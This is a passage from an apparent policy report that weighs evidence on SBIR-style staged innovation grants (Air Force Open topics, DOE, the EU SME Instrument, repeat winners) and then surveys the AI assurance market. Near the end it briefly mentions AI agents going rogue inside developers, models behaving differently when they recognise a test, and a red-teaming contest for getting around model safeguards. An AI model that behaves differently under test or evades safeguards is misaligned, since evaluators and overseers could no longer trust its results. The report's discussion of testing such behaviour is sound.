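|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later non-SBIR defense contract | −8.6 | +11.4 | −2.0 | +7.4 |
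| Venture funding | −0.6 | +11.8 | +0.4 | +11.2 |
| A patent | −8.7 | +8.9 | −1.5 | +9.5 |
| A highly original patent | −1.4 | +7.0 | −2.5 | +6.6 |
| More than one later SBIR award | +9.3 | −0.7 | +3.2 | −3.5 |

Howell and colleagues treat a defense contract worth at least $50,000 as a sign that the military adopted a company's technology. But they can't link a contract to a particular project, so a company that won an award for one product and later sold the Air Force a different one would count as a success.

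A patent's originality score is 1 − Σ*c*², where each *c* is the share of its citations that go to one class of earlier patents. A patent that cites only one class scores 0, and one that cites four classes equally scores 0.75. A patent is "highly original" if its score is above the median.

These effects are large relative to the averages in the main sample, where 16.6% of companies later won a defense contract and 9.2% raised venture capital. Howell and colleagues put the venture effect at 178% of the average, and their summary of the study for Microeconomic Insights, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, repeats the figure. This looks like a mistake, since the venture effect of 11.8 points is about 130% of 9.2%. The estimates also depend on which companies are in the sample. In a working paper first released in 2021 and revised in 2023, Howell, Rathje and colleagues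 used a broader sample from the same years and estimated effects of 6 points for venture funding and 9.8 for defense contracts.

At $50,000 per award, a 12-point gain means the Air Force paid a little over $400,000 for each additional venture-backed company, compared with about $1.7 million at DOE. Neither figure includes Phase II spending.

All the Open results come from only six competitions, which makes the usual margins of error unreliable. Howell and colleagues therefore checked how often chance alone would produce a gap between Open and Conventional as large as the real one, using companies within two ranks of the cutoff. It would do so about 1% of the time or less for venture funding and patents, and 7% of the time for defense contracts. Rathje works for the Air Force, although the study's code is public and its methods are standard.

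The main sample is too small to show that Conventional awards have no effect. It can't rule out an increase of eight percentage points in the chance of raising venture capital, nearly as large as the increase from DOE's awards. The full set of proposals rules out an increase much above one point, though few of these companies ever raised venture capital. Conventional awards did no better in 2003–16, before Open topics existed, so the Open program can't have caused their poor results by drawing away the best proposals.

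Conventional awards did lead to more SBIR awards. Winning one raised a company's chance of winning more than one later award by an estimated 9.3 points, and a single Phase II award wouldn't count. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect also appears in the larger sample and in the earlier years. Critics call companies that live on such awards "SBIR mills". Open topics showed no such effect, but they were new, and a company that first won in 2019 had little time to become a habitual winner by January 2023.

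### Is it openness, or the companies it attracts?

Open topics drew different companies than Conventional topics did. Open applicants were more likely to be in the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, and about 10% had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of Conventional applicants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that about 43% of the Air Force's Open winners had no earlier federal contracts, compared with 14% of Conventional winners.

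A regression discontinuity doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't make Open applicants comparable with Conventional ones. Either kind of award might help startups but not established defense researchers. If so, the Air Force could recruit more startups and keep specifying what it wants. Howell and colleagues try to rule this out in three ways.

The researchers control for each company's age, number of employees and technology, which they classify using software that sorts proposals into 25 groups by their wording. With these controls, the gap between Open and Conventional hardly changes. They also split the sample by company age and size, and conclude that young or small companies don't drive the results.

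That is right for defense contracts but not for venture funding. Among companies below the median age of four years, winning an Open award raised the chance of venture funding by about 18 percentage points. Among older companies, the gain was about 5 percentage points, and the gap between Open and Conventional disappeared. Controls also can't capture everything that matters, such as whether a company already has a product that civilians want to buy. Howell and colleagues calculate that, on worst-case assumptions, such unmeasured differences could explain about half of the gap in contracts and venture funding.

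**Comparing broad and narrow Conventional topics.** Some Conventional topics leave more room for ideas than others. To measure this, the software turns each proposal's abstract into a list of numbers, *v*, that represents the meaning of its words. It then calculates how similar each proposal is to the average proposal for the topic, *m*:

similarity = (*v* · *m*) / (|*v*| |*m*|).

If these scores vary a lot within a topic, companies proposed very different things, and the topic counts as broad. The spread averages 0.21 for Conventional topics and 0.65 for Open ones.

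Winning in the broadest third of Conventional topics raised the chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning in the rest. The difference for defense contracts was 6.2 points, but it shrank to 4.0 with controls and could then have been due to chance. There was essentially no difference for venture funding.

This is a clever test, but its results may reflect a topic's subject as well as its breadth. One of the broadest topics was a wearable device to detect chemical hazards, and one of the narrowest was a change to a model of landing-gear fatigue. Factories and fire departments might buy the device, but hardly anyone outside aviation wants the landing-gear model, however loosely the Air Force words its request.

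The study includes 507 companies that applied to a Conventional topic before 2018 and later to an Open one. For these companies, winning an Open award raised the chance of a defense contract by 16.4 percentage points, of a patent by 11.2 and of venture funding by 6.2, although only the contract result is clearly more than chance. This is the best evidence that Open topics can help established defense companies as well as newcomers.

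This comparison doesn't show that the same companies gained less from Conventional awards. Howell and colleagues describe the Conventional effect in this group as near zero, but their estimate for defense contracts is a fall of 28 points, with a margin of error of 44 points either way. A company may also send a different project to each competition, such as a commercial product to one and custom research to the other. That isn't really an objection to openness, since much of its purpose is to get companies to bring different projects.

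The working paper also compares the Open program with two other reforms that the Department of Defense tried in 2018, a comparison the later version leaves out. Those reforms kept specific topics but offered faster contracts and recruited in startup hubs. They attracted companies similar to those in the Open program, but Open had larger effects.

Together, the tests make it likely that openness helps with patents and probably with defense contracts. They give much less support for an effect on venture funding among companies of the same kind. For venture funding, attracting young companies that investors might want to fund seems to matter a lot.

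The tests also can't separate openness from the program's other features, such as its matching offer. In later Open rounds, a Phase I winner that raised outside money could ask the Air Force to match it in Phase II, which gives investors a reason to invest whatever the topic. Howell and colleagues conclude that Open awards raised venture funding even without matching. The gain is still 9.3 points when they count only venture money that the Air Force didn't match. But in the rounds that offered no matching, which had just 235 applicants, the estimate is 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 19 points. (These figures are from their table. The text gives 4 and 7.4 points for the same two estimates.) Matching could therefore account for some of the effect.

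### What a $50,000 award can show an investor

Howell's explanation for the DOE results was that grants paid for prototypes. This can't be what happened in the Open program, where the money paid for three months of work and a report.

Howell and colleagues think the award instead helped companies find a customer. Suppose the methane-sensor company spends its three months talking to the engineers who maintain air bases, and some say they would use the sensor. The company can then show investors that a very large buyer may want its product, and the claim is more believable because a Phase III contract needs no new competition. A DOE winner had no such buyer. Finding a customer also differs from certification because the company has to do work to learn whether the military can use its product.

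Some of the evidence fits. About half of the winners' later defense contracts came from outside the Air Force, so whatever they learned about selling to the military wasn't limited to one office. The gap between Open and Conventional in defense contracts was also larger, at 16.4 points instead of 9.4, among companies outside the aerospace and defense industry, which had the most to learn about military needs. (The margins of error overlap heavily.)

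But Howell and colleagues don't show that the companies that found a military customer were the ones that raised venture capital. The results by age suggest that they may have been different companies. The venture gains were mostly among young companies, while defense contracts rose by about 18 points for older companies and only 4 for young ones. The explanation is still plausible, since investors could have been betting on contracts that hadn't arrived yet, but it is largely untested.

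The prospect of Phase II money may also have attracted investors. Phase II awards averaged about $830,000, and around half of applicants won one, including every company that had raised venture capital in the year after Phase I. An investor could therefore expect the government to add a large sum without taking equity. Phase II awards had no measurable effect of their own, at least in Conventional topics, the only ones with enough data, but this may be because investors had counted on the money in advance. If so, cutting Phase II to fund more first awards, as Howell once proposed for DOE, would make the first awards less valuable.

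The program's best-known success is Anduril, a venture-backed maker of military hardware and software founded in 2017. Howell and colleagues report that its first US government contract was an Open award in 2019. By the end of 2023, it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command. In 2024, the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new drone aircraft, over Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

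Anduril shows that a company can go from an Open award to a major weapons program, but its success is very weak evidence that the award was the reason. Anduril set out to sell to the military and already had investors, so it might well have got there without the $50,000. The rocket company Aevum won an Open award in July 2019. It won a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September, before three months of Phase I work could have ended, so it's hard to believe that the award led to the contract.

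Conventional topics have success stories too. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a $149,000 award in 2016 to work on gimbals (pivoting supports) and a $7.5 million Air Force contract for gimbals in 2018. Both programs look effective when judged by their best companies, but comparing winners with losing applicants shows a difference between them. That comparison records only whether a company won a contract, so Anduril's $756 million counts the same as Aevum's $4.9 million.

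### When a specified topic may still be better

The study measures new suppliers, venture funding and patents, which are what the Open program was trying to achieve. A Conventional topic may have a more modest aim. A good replacement for silver paint could save the Air Force money on every aircraft and still attract no venture capital. If the winner sold its coating to Lockheed Martin and not to the Air Force, the sale probably wouldn't count as a defense contract either. Howell and colleagues reply that SBIR technology reaches the military only through a later contract. That is a fair answer for most products, but less so for parts and materials that go into aircraft another company builds.

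Specifying the technology makes most sense when the government knows what it needs and nobody else will ask for it. One Conventional topic sought large lithium-ion batteries for intercontinental ballistic missiles. Few companies would develop these for civilian customers and then find a military use. Howell and colleagues expect open calls to work best for modular technology with low entry costs and a civilian market, a description that fits drone software much better than missiles or nuclear submarines. An agency that needed tests for a particular AI danger might have a similar reason to specify them.

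Open calls also bring in many ideas the funder can't use, and evaluators have to compare proposals that have nothing in common. The Air Force largely avoided these comparisons by funding more than half of its Open applicants. A program with money for only one applicant in ten would have to choose more carefully, and nobody has tested whether an Open topic would do as well at that funding rate.

DOE's topics fall between the two extremes. They name a field, such as solar hardware and software or geothermal energy, and let companies decide what to build. DOE got good results without going as far as the Air Force, though its topics may not be the whole reason. It also gave about half of its 2019 awards to companies that hadn't won in the previous three years, compared with a quarter at the Department of Defense.

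Agencies don't agree on what counts as an open topic. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) examined nearly 1,000 topics and found that three agencies labeled many solicitations "conventional" even though they were as broad as other agencies' "open" ones. By the agencies' own labels, open topics accounted for about half of the $4.5 billion in SBIR and STTR awards in fiscal year 2023. Four agencies, including NSF, used only open topics, and four used none.

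In 2022 Congress required every part of the Department of Defense with an SBIR program to run at least one Open topic a year, modeled on the Air Force's. Since the programs restarted in April 2026, the department (now also called the Department of War) has said that its SBIR spending will follow a list of critical technology areas. The two policies are compatible if the department names the area and lets companies choose the product, much as DOE does.

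## Do other grant programs show the same effects?

Some do, but the evidence is more mixed than the Department of Energy (DOE) results suggest. The European Union's version of SBIR raised companies' chances of getting outside investment by about as much as DOE's first awards did, though with grants more than ten times as large. Japan's version had no visible effect. A well-known early study of SBIR itself concluded that companies cut their own research spending by a dollar for every dollar they were awarded.

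Much of the disagreement comes from which companies the researchers studied. Grants have mostly helped small, young companies, and the evidence that they help established ones is much weaker.

### Why the two early studies disagreed

In *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, one of the first statistical studies of SBIR, Lerner (1999) matched early SBIR winners with similar companies and followed both groups for a decade. The winners grew faster and were more likely to attract venture capital. But only winners in regions with a lot of venture capital activity outperformed their matches, and companies with several awards did no better than those with one.

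A researcher can match companies only on what a database records, such as size and industry. Agency reviewers also read the proposals, so the winners may have been better companies to begin with.

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tried to remove this bias. He needed something that changes how many awards a company wins but has nothing to do with how good the company is. He used the SBIR budgets of the agencies that the company could apply to. Agencies must spend these budgets, so a company in a well-funded field should win more awards than an equally good company in a poorly funded one. In simplified form, he estimated two equations together:

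*A* = *a* + *bB* + *cX* + *u*

*Y* = *d* + *βA* + *gX* + *e*.

*A* is the number of awards a company won, *B* is the budget available to it, and *X* covers its size, age, patents and other characteristics. *Y* is the company's later employment or research spending. *β*, the effect of one award, is meant to reflect only the differences in awards that come from budgets.

Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle*, a shorter account of the same work, uses data on 513 companies, most of which had applied for Phase II awards in 1990–92. A simple regression linked each award to about 2% more employees. With the budget method, the estimate fell to about 1% and Wallsten could no longer distinguish it from zero. Companies cut their own research spending by about $530,000 per award, more than the roughly $500,000 each award was worth.

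That second result rests on only 81 companies, all publicly traded, because other companies don't have to disclose their research spending. They are an odd group to judge SBIR by, since the typical SBIR winner has about five employees. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a cut of about $80,000 to one of about $980,000, or from a sixth of the award to nearly twice its value.

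The budget method may also be flawed. The Department of Defense has by far the largest SBIR budget, and military spending was falling in the early 1990s. If defense companies cut their research because of that decline, the method would wrongly attribute the cuts to the awards.

Lerner and Wallsten studied different things. Lerner followed companies for ten years, while Wallsten measured outcomes within a year or two of the awards, when a company developing a product might have nothing to sell yet. Lerner's results probably also partly reflect the agencies' good choices of companies. Wallsten's result on research comes from companies that had plenty of private money to withdraw.

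Wallsten himself wanted agencies to reveal which applicants had narrowly lost, because comparing them with the winners would be a better test. He also backed the economist Adam Jaffe's idea of making some awards at random. Howell's DOE study compared narrow losers with winners, and its results are hard to reconcile with full crowding out among small companies. But she didn't measure companies' own research budgets, so she didn't retest Wallsten's claim about listed companies. Both findings could easily be right, since a listed company can move money to another project when it wins an award, and a five-person startup usually can't.

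Later studies also disagree about jobs. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* (Myers, Lanahan and Johnson, 2025) reviews the research and concludes that the more rigorous studies generally found no significant effect on employment, but Howell's follow-up for DOE found 19% more employees. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the main employment study the review cites uses state programs that add money to a federal award. It therefore measures the effect of extra money on a company that has already won.

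### Europe's version of SBIR

The European Union modeled its SME Instrument on SBIR and launched it in 2014 with about €3 billion to spend by 2020. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) uses the confidential rankings for 176 competitions held in 2014–17. The competitions drew 14,904 applications from companies in more than 40 countries and almost every industry, and led to 719 grants averaging €1.6 million. The typical applicant was five years old and had eight employees.

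Four outside experts scored each proposal remotely, without knowing each other's scores or how many grants there would be. The agency funded the highest-scoring companies until the money ran out. Santoleri and colleagues could therefore use a regression discontinuity, as Howell did, but across a much broader range of companies.

Winning raised a company's chance of getting private equity investment by 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with an average of 4% among applicants. Citation-weighted patents rose by 15 to 31% and employment by 24 to 33%. The effects were generally larger for younger and smaller companies, as they were at DOE.

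The grants also seem to have prevented some failures, but the estimated size of the effect isn't believable. Santoleri and colleagues describe the fall in the likelihood of failure as "over 100%", which is impossible. They probably got this result because they fitted a straight line to a rare event, since only about 6% of applicants had failed by 2019. The follow-up was also short, and they could match only 74% of applications to company records.

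At €1.6 million per grant, the European program spent roughly €14 million to €23 million for each additional company that raised private equity. DOE spent about $1.7 million per additional venture-backed company on Phase I, or $6.5 million with Phase II included. The comparison is a bit unfair to Europe, because its grants paid for most of a product's development and not just a first test. The programs look much closer on patents. Santoleri and colleagues calculate about 0.76 extra patents per million euros in Europe and 0.88 to 0.96 for DOE.

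### A quality label with no money attached

The European program also allows a direct test of the certification effect, because some companies received official approval but no money. Companies that scored at least 12 out of 15 but didn't get a grant because the budget had run out received a "Seal of Excellence", which was meant to help them find money elsewhere.

Santoleri and colleagues compared companies just above the cutoff for the seal with those just below it. They found no reliable difference in investment, patents, private equity, growth or failure. A difference in revenue appeared in one version of the analysis but not in others.

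This is the most direct evidence available on certification, and it supports Howell's view that the money matters more. It doesn't quite rule out a certification effect from winning a grant, because investors may reasonably have treated the seal as a much weaker signal than a grant. In an average competition, about 36% of applicants got the seal while only about 7% got a grant, and the seal also showed that the company had failed to win one.

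Santoleri and colleagues found that patents rose before private equity investment did, and that the larger grants accounted for most of the effects. This evidence is indirect, but both results fit the idea that companies used the money to develop something that investors then wanted to fund.

### Small first grants that did nothing

The European program also offered €50,000 grants for feasibility studies, but the EU later dropped them. In an earlier version of their paper, Santoleri and colleagues found that these grants had no effect on company performance. They suggest that the grants were too small and paid for work too far from the market.

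Award size can't be the whole explanation, because the Air Force's Open awards were about as small and did increase winners' venture funding. The table compares the awards by what a winner could do next.

| Award | Typical size | Did winning open the way to a larger award? | Effect on the chance of outside equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Phase I | $150,000 | Yes | Up 9 points |
| Air Force Open Phase I | $50,000 | Yes | Up 12 points |
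| Air Force Conventional Phase I | $150,000 | Yes | No measurable effect |
| EU feasibility grant | €50,000 | No | No measurable effect |
| EU development grant | €1.6 million | No later stage | Up 7 to 12 points |

European companies could apply for the large grant without winning the small one first, and winners of the small grant were no more likely to get the large one. An Air Force winner, by contrast, had a decent chance of a Phase II award worth $830,000 and a reason to talk to a possible customer. A small first award is probably worth much more when it leads to further opportunities. But this is a guess based on a handful of very different programs, and the Conventional awards show that a path to Phase II isn't enough by itself.

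Results from other programs are mixed. *Evaluation of the Small Business Innovation Research Program in Japan*, by Inoue and Yamaguchi, compared winners with matched companies and found no advantage in sales, employment or patents. Santoleri and colleagues cite two other studies. One found that a Chinese program had no effect on survival, patents or venture funding. The other found that a Michigan program helped companies survive and raise money but didn't increase their patents. So a government can copy the basic idea of SBIR without getting DOE's results.

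### What other companies gain

Studies that compare grant winners with losing applicants leave out the benefits to everyone else. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, tried to measure those benefits for DOE grants. They estimated that for every patent a grant recipient produces, other inventors produce three more.

The method relies on some states adding their own money to a company's federal award. Suppose DOE makes equal awards for methane sensors and battery coatings, but more of the sensor companies happen to be in states that add money. Sensor research then gets more funding for a reason unrelated to how promising it is. If sensor patents later rise faster than battery coating patents, the extra money is a likely cause.

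To apply this method, Myers and Lanahan had to identify the patents related to each grant. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, they compared the wording of DOE's topics with descriptions of patent classes. This let them count inventions that never cited a recipient's patent, including many in technologies quite different from those DOE was funding.

Santoleri and colleagues report a cost of roughly $1.3 million per patent, based on Myers and Lanahan's estimates. If that money produces one patent by a grant recipient and, through spillovers, three by others, the cost per patent falls to about $325,000.

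However, patents are a crude measure of benefits, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. They call for measures such as lower emissions or better health, converted into dollars. States that add money to awards may also help the same industries in other ways, which could inflate the estimate. The three-to-one ratio is good evidence that spillovers are large, but it doesn't measure their value in dollars.

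### What the official reviews add

The National Academies have reviewed SBIR and STTR at several agencies and reached generally positive conclusions. Cohen, Feldman and Stern, who took part in the reviews, summarize them in Issues in Science and Technology. The reviews cover many more companies than Howell's study, but most of their evidence is weaker.

The DOE review draws on Howell's results and on those of Myers and Lanahan, so it doesn't independently confirm the research above. NSF grant winners were more likely than other companies to patent, raise private capital, be acquired or go public. The grants could explain this, but so could NSF's choice of good companies.

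The review of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a more useful comparison. It found that NIH's small-business awards produced about as many patents and clinical studies per dollar as its standard research grants, known as R01s. SBIR money comes out of the same research budget, so this is a rough test of what the public gives up by reserving money for small companies. On these two measures, the public gives up little. About a third of NIH's winners later received either a trademark or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, but this statistic is less useful because trademarking a brand name is much easier than getting a medical device cleared.

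Cohen and colleagues report that companies attract more than $4 in other Department of Defense funding for every SBIR or STTR dollar from the department. *Overview of the SBIR Program* (Feldman, 2025) describes the $4 as follow-on research and development money, so it doesn't represent military purchases of finished products. Myers and colleagues instead count all federal contracts outside SBIR and find $2.70 for each SBIR dollar in 2000–2021.

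Neither ratio measures SBIR's effect. To treat their ratio as a return on the program, Myers and colleagues have to assume that the companies would have won no federal contracts without SBIR, and that the government wouldn't have given the work to anyone else. They admit these are large assumptions. The first is false for at least some companies, since applicants that lost Air Force competitions also later won defense contracts.

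### Are repeat winners a problem?

Wallsten cites a government report that found that 24 companies won more than 100 awards each between 1983 and 1998. Foster-Miller of Massachusetts won the most, with almost 600.

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) has more recent data. Between 2012 and 2023, 5,542 companies won Phase I awards from the department, and 55% of them won only one. Companies with more than 50 Phase I awards from any agency in the previous five years received 13% of the department's Phase I awards. There were only 8 to 19 such companies in any year.

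In her summary for NBER, Howell writes that in both the DOE and Air Force programs, awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger companies that win many of them. Neither study measured how much the companies spent on research themselves, so they can't confirm this. The results do show smaller benefits for frequent winners, but an award that fails to attract venture capital might still pay for work that the company wouldn't otherwise have done.

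Cohen and colleagues reply that we should expect repeat awards in defense. A company has to learn to deal with military laboratories, contracting officers, classified information and large contractors, and few small companies can do all of this. On this view, frequent winners are a standing group of specialists that the military can call on when private demand is unreliable.

They support the argument with a chart of companies' chances of getting defense money outside SBIR and STTR. It divides companies into those with fewer than four awards and those with more than five, and shows increases of 23 to 54 percentage points across the two groups and two kinds of funding. The chart can't settle this dispute, because the critics are worried about "SBIR mills" with 50 or 100 awards, and it groups those with companies that have only six.

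Feldman makes a claim that is closer to the point, which is that only companies with more than 50 awards went on to sell to the department through procurement. But companies with many awards also have many chances to make a sale. If each award has a chance *q* of leading to a sale, a company with *n* awards makes at least one sale with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is 2% for every company. A company with one award then has a 2% chance of a sale, while a company with 60 awards has a 70% chance, even though each of its awards is no more likely to lead to one. A fair comparison would count sales per award or per dollar.

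The National Academies do make one comparison per award. For awards made in 2012–18, about 60% of frequent winners' Phase I awards led to Phase II, compared with 45–50% for other companies. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that was good at writing proposals but bad at making products would also do well on this measure. At least one part of the department hides applicants' names and award histories from reviewers, which helps rule out favoritism but not skillful proposal writing.

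Myers and colleagues cite a study in which companies with more previous awards were less successful at commercialization, but companies with more previous awards in a relevant technology were more successful. This fits the idea that experience helps when it is relevant. They also find that the concentration of awards has stayed roughly flat since the program began. It should have risen if a few companies were gradually capturing the program, although concentration could equally have been too high all along.

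Some frequent winners probably supply things the military needs and can't easily get elsewhere. But nobody has shown that another award to one of them is worth more than the same award to a newcomer, and Howell's results suggest that on average it is worth less. The best test would compare frequent winners that narrowly won an award with those that narrowly lost, and count what the military later bought from each group.

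### What Congress did about them

Congress has mostly responded by setting performance benchmarks for companies with many awards. The 2011 renewal of the programs required these companies to turn enough of their Phase I awards into Phase II awards and to show some commercial success. A company that failed couldn't apply for new Phase I awards for a year.

A 2022 law added stricter standards. A company with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years must now win at least one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards, double the previous rate. A company with more than 50 Phase II awards in ten years must average a minimum amount of private sales or investment per award, and the minimum is higher for companies with more than 100 awards. Companies that fall short are limited for one year in how many awards they can receive from each agency.

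The first of these standards is odd, because it requires companies accused of depending on government awards to win more of them. A project that wins two Phase II awards can also count twice. The sales standard makes more sense, because a company can meet it only by attracting private customers or investors.

The 2026 law also limits applications. Crowell & Moring's law-firm alert *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) explains that, starting in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, each agency must set its own cap on proposals. An agency can apply the cap per company, per solicitation or per topic. It can waive the cap for urgent topics, up to 5% of its topics in a year.

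Cohen and colleagues object that Congress added these caps without removing the earlier benchmarks, leaving companies and agencies with more paperwork. The National Academies likewise argue that the 2022 standards burden the whole defense program to police a handful of companies. They also worry about the effect on states with little venture capital, where frequent winners are often located.

A cap could still help, because a company limited to ten proposals instead of 40 will presumably send its best ten. It will do harm where a company has 40 good ideas. An agency can also get more newcomers without a cap by changing what it asks for. As the Air Force adopted Open topics, the share of its Phase I awards going to frequent winners fell from 12.7% to 6.4%.

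### When staged grants have worked

The most consistent result is that grants do more for young, small companies that are new to the program. This holds for DOE, the Air Force's Open topics and the European program. The evidence of crowding out is strongest for Wallsten's listed companies, which already had access to money.

The award also has to change what a company can do, either by paying for technical work or by helping it find a customer or raise more money. The European seal and the €50,000 grants did little of either.

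It is less clear whether companies need investors nearby. Lerner found benefits only in regions with plenty of venture capital, and Howell found larger effects in cities with plenty of it. In Europe, however, the effect on private equity was about the same in richer and poorer regions. Large European grants may have helped companies develop far enough that location mattered less, whereas a company with a small first award has to look for its next funder almost immediately.

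None of these studies shows that staging itself helps. They measure what happens to companies that win an award, and don't compare a staged program with one that pays the same total at once. Europe's large grants worked without a compulsory first stage. Bhattacharya's model of the Navy's program, described by Myers and colleagues, suggests that merging Phases I and II could improve the program. A simulation is limited evidence, but it's a reason not to credit the stages with everything the grants achieved.

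Myers and colleagues also argue that small companies are best at problems that are cheap to work on, risky and easy to specify. Many of their success stories are measurement tools. Picometrix developed an instrument that inspects the seams between panels on the F-35 fighter, and Fuchs Consulting found a way to inspect bridges without stopping traffic. They argue that markets tend to supply too few such tools because the tools produce information, which is hard to charge for. The same could be true of tests for AI systems, although an acceptable gap between two panels is much easier to specify than acceptable behavior by a chatbot. Both companies also measured things that aircraft manufacturers or bridge owners already had good reason to check.

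## Who sells AI assurance today, and is money what they lack?

Most firms that sell AI assurance help ordinary businesses manage their AI tools and comply with the law. Very few can examine frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which a handful of large developers build.

Most of these firms don't mainly lack money, though more would help some of them. Investors already fund AI security companies generously. Organizations that test frontier models have more trouble getting access to the models and hiring people who understand them than raising money. A first grant could make the biggest difference to young companies developing tests that would benefit the public but few customers pay for yet.

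### Who the suppliers are

METR, a nonprofit in California, tests whether frontier models have dangerous capabilities, including the ability to do AI research themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this ability is growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR has also run a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside AI developers go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The same four companies are customers of Irregular, an Israeli security testing company, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026).

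Many more companies sell security to businesses that use AI. AIR Security, for example, makes a firewall for AI agents that reportedly checks their plugins for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, 2026). A customer who buys a firewall gets protection but no independent judgment about whether the AI system is trustworthy. Gray Swan does something closer to testing by offering outsiders $300,000 in prizes for finding ways around the safeguards of leading companies' models (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

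Governance vendors sell software and advice that help organizations keep track of their AI. A bank with 200 AI tools might use the software to list them, record who approved each one and note which laws apply. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts these vendors' services into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting. IAPP's *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) leaves out companies that sell only a single evaluation tool, so it mostly describes the compliance market.

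Accounting and certification firms are extending their business to AI. Schellman, which assesses companies' cybersecurity, now sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive describes a new joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over customer data, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Large contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, also compete for this work (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026).

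Besides METR, the nonprofits include Transluce, a research lab, and AVERI, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote independent auditing.

Whether all of these are third parties depends on the definition. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company they are checking, and calls a hired auditor a second party. The UK government uses the term more loosely and includes firms that the developer hires.

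### What the British figures count

The UK's technology department, DSIT, estimates in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. It divides the firms into four groups.

| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
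| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The largest group of AI assurance suppliers is companies that build AI themselves. DSIT suggests this is because developers can see how models are made and outsiders usually can't. The figures exclude nonprofits and universities because they don't sell commercial services.

A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeated the total of 524 but also gave a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", citing the same research. The government doesn't explain the second number, and no combination of the four groups adds up to it. Most likely, 524 includes foreign companies that operate in the UK and 161 counts only those based there, though this is a guess. It would mean that about 31% of the suppliers are UK-based, which is plausible.

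The roadmap also describes third-party firms as a "relatively small portion" of the market without giving a figure. DSIT's data allow a rough estimate. If only specialists count, third parties make up 16% of the firms and produce £360 million, or 36% of the value. Including every diversified firm raises the share of firms to 51% but adds very few people, since specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce.

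Even the count of 84 specialists may be too high. DSIT found only 17 in 2023, and its later security research notes that the higher count relies on broad terms such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI". Some of these firms probably advise companies on policy and never test a model.

According to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Brundage told congressional staff in December 2025 that the US regulator of financial auditors employs about 800 people, likely more than the whole AI assurance field. Yet DSIT counts nearly 16 times that many people working in the field in Britain alone. Both figures can be roughly right only if Brundage meant independent evaluators, because DSIT's total includes consultants, software vendors and developers' own staff. His comparison was offhand, but it probably gives a better idea of how many people could examine a frontier model.

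Forecasts for this market are even less reliable. DSIT's 2024 report projected £6.53 billion of value added by 2035 if growth continued at its recent rate. The 2025 roadmap projects £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to adopting AI disappear.

### Why compliance firms can't simply move to the frontier

Firms in the broad AI assurance market sell mostly to industries that already pay for other kinds of checks. The specialist firms DSIT identified have many customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% had heard of compliance audits, but only 35% had heard of red teaming, which is routine for frontier models.

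British police, for example, sent their live facial recognition system to the National Physical Laboratory for independent testing of its accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company, according to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026). The question was fairly well defined, because the testers could show the system faces whose identities they knew and count its mistakes for each group of people.

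Testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities is much less well defined. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network has to build a realistic network, give the model suitable tools, and then judge whether a failure reflects the model's limits or only a badly designed test. The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. An accountant who is good at checking whether a company followed its own safety policy has little preparation for this work.

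Even firms that run technical tests may miss important risks. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance. They don't check how often a model creates software vulnerabilities, for example, or how much its answers vary.

So a government could fund dozens of new assurance firms without adding much capacity to examine frontier models. This would be fine if it wanted to help hospitals and banks choose AI products, but it should decide which market to expand before writing the grant rules.

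### What holds suppliers back

The UK roadmap lists four barriers for third-party assurance firms: unclear quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little joint research. The lack of joint research is directly a money problem, and the skills shortage is partly one.

Customers have no reliable way to judge an assurer's *quality*. Technical standards are still developing, and when the roadmap came out, no organization with official UK accreditation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, found problematic metrics in about 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed. That figure probably overstates how many tools would mislead a user, since it includes tools that only mention such a metric.

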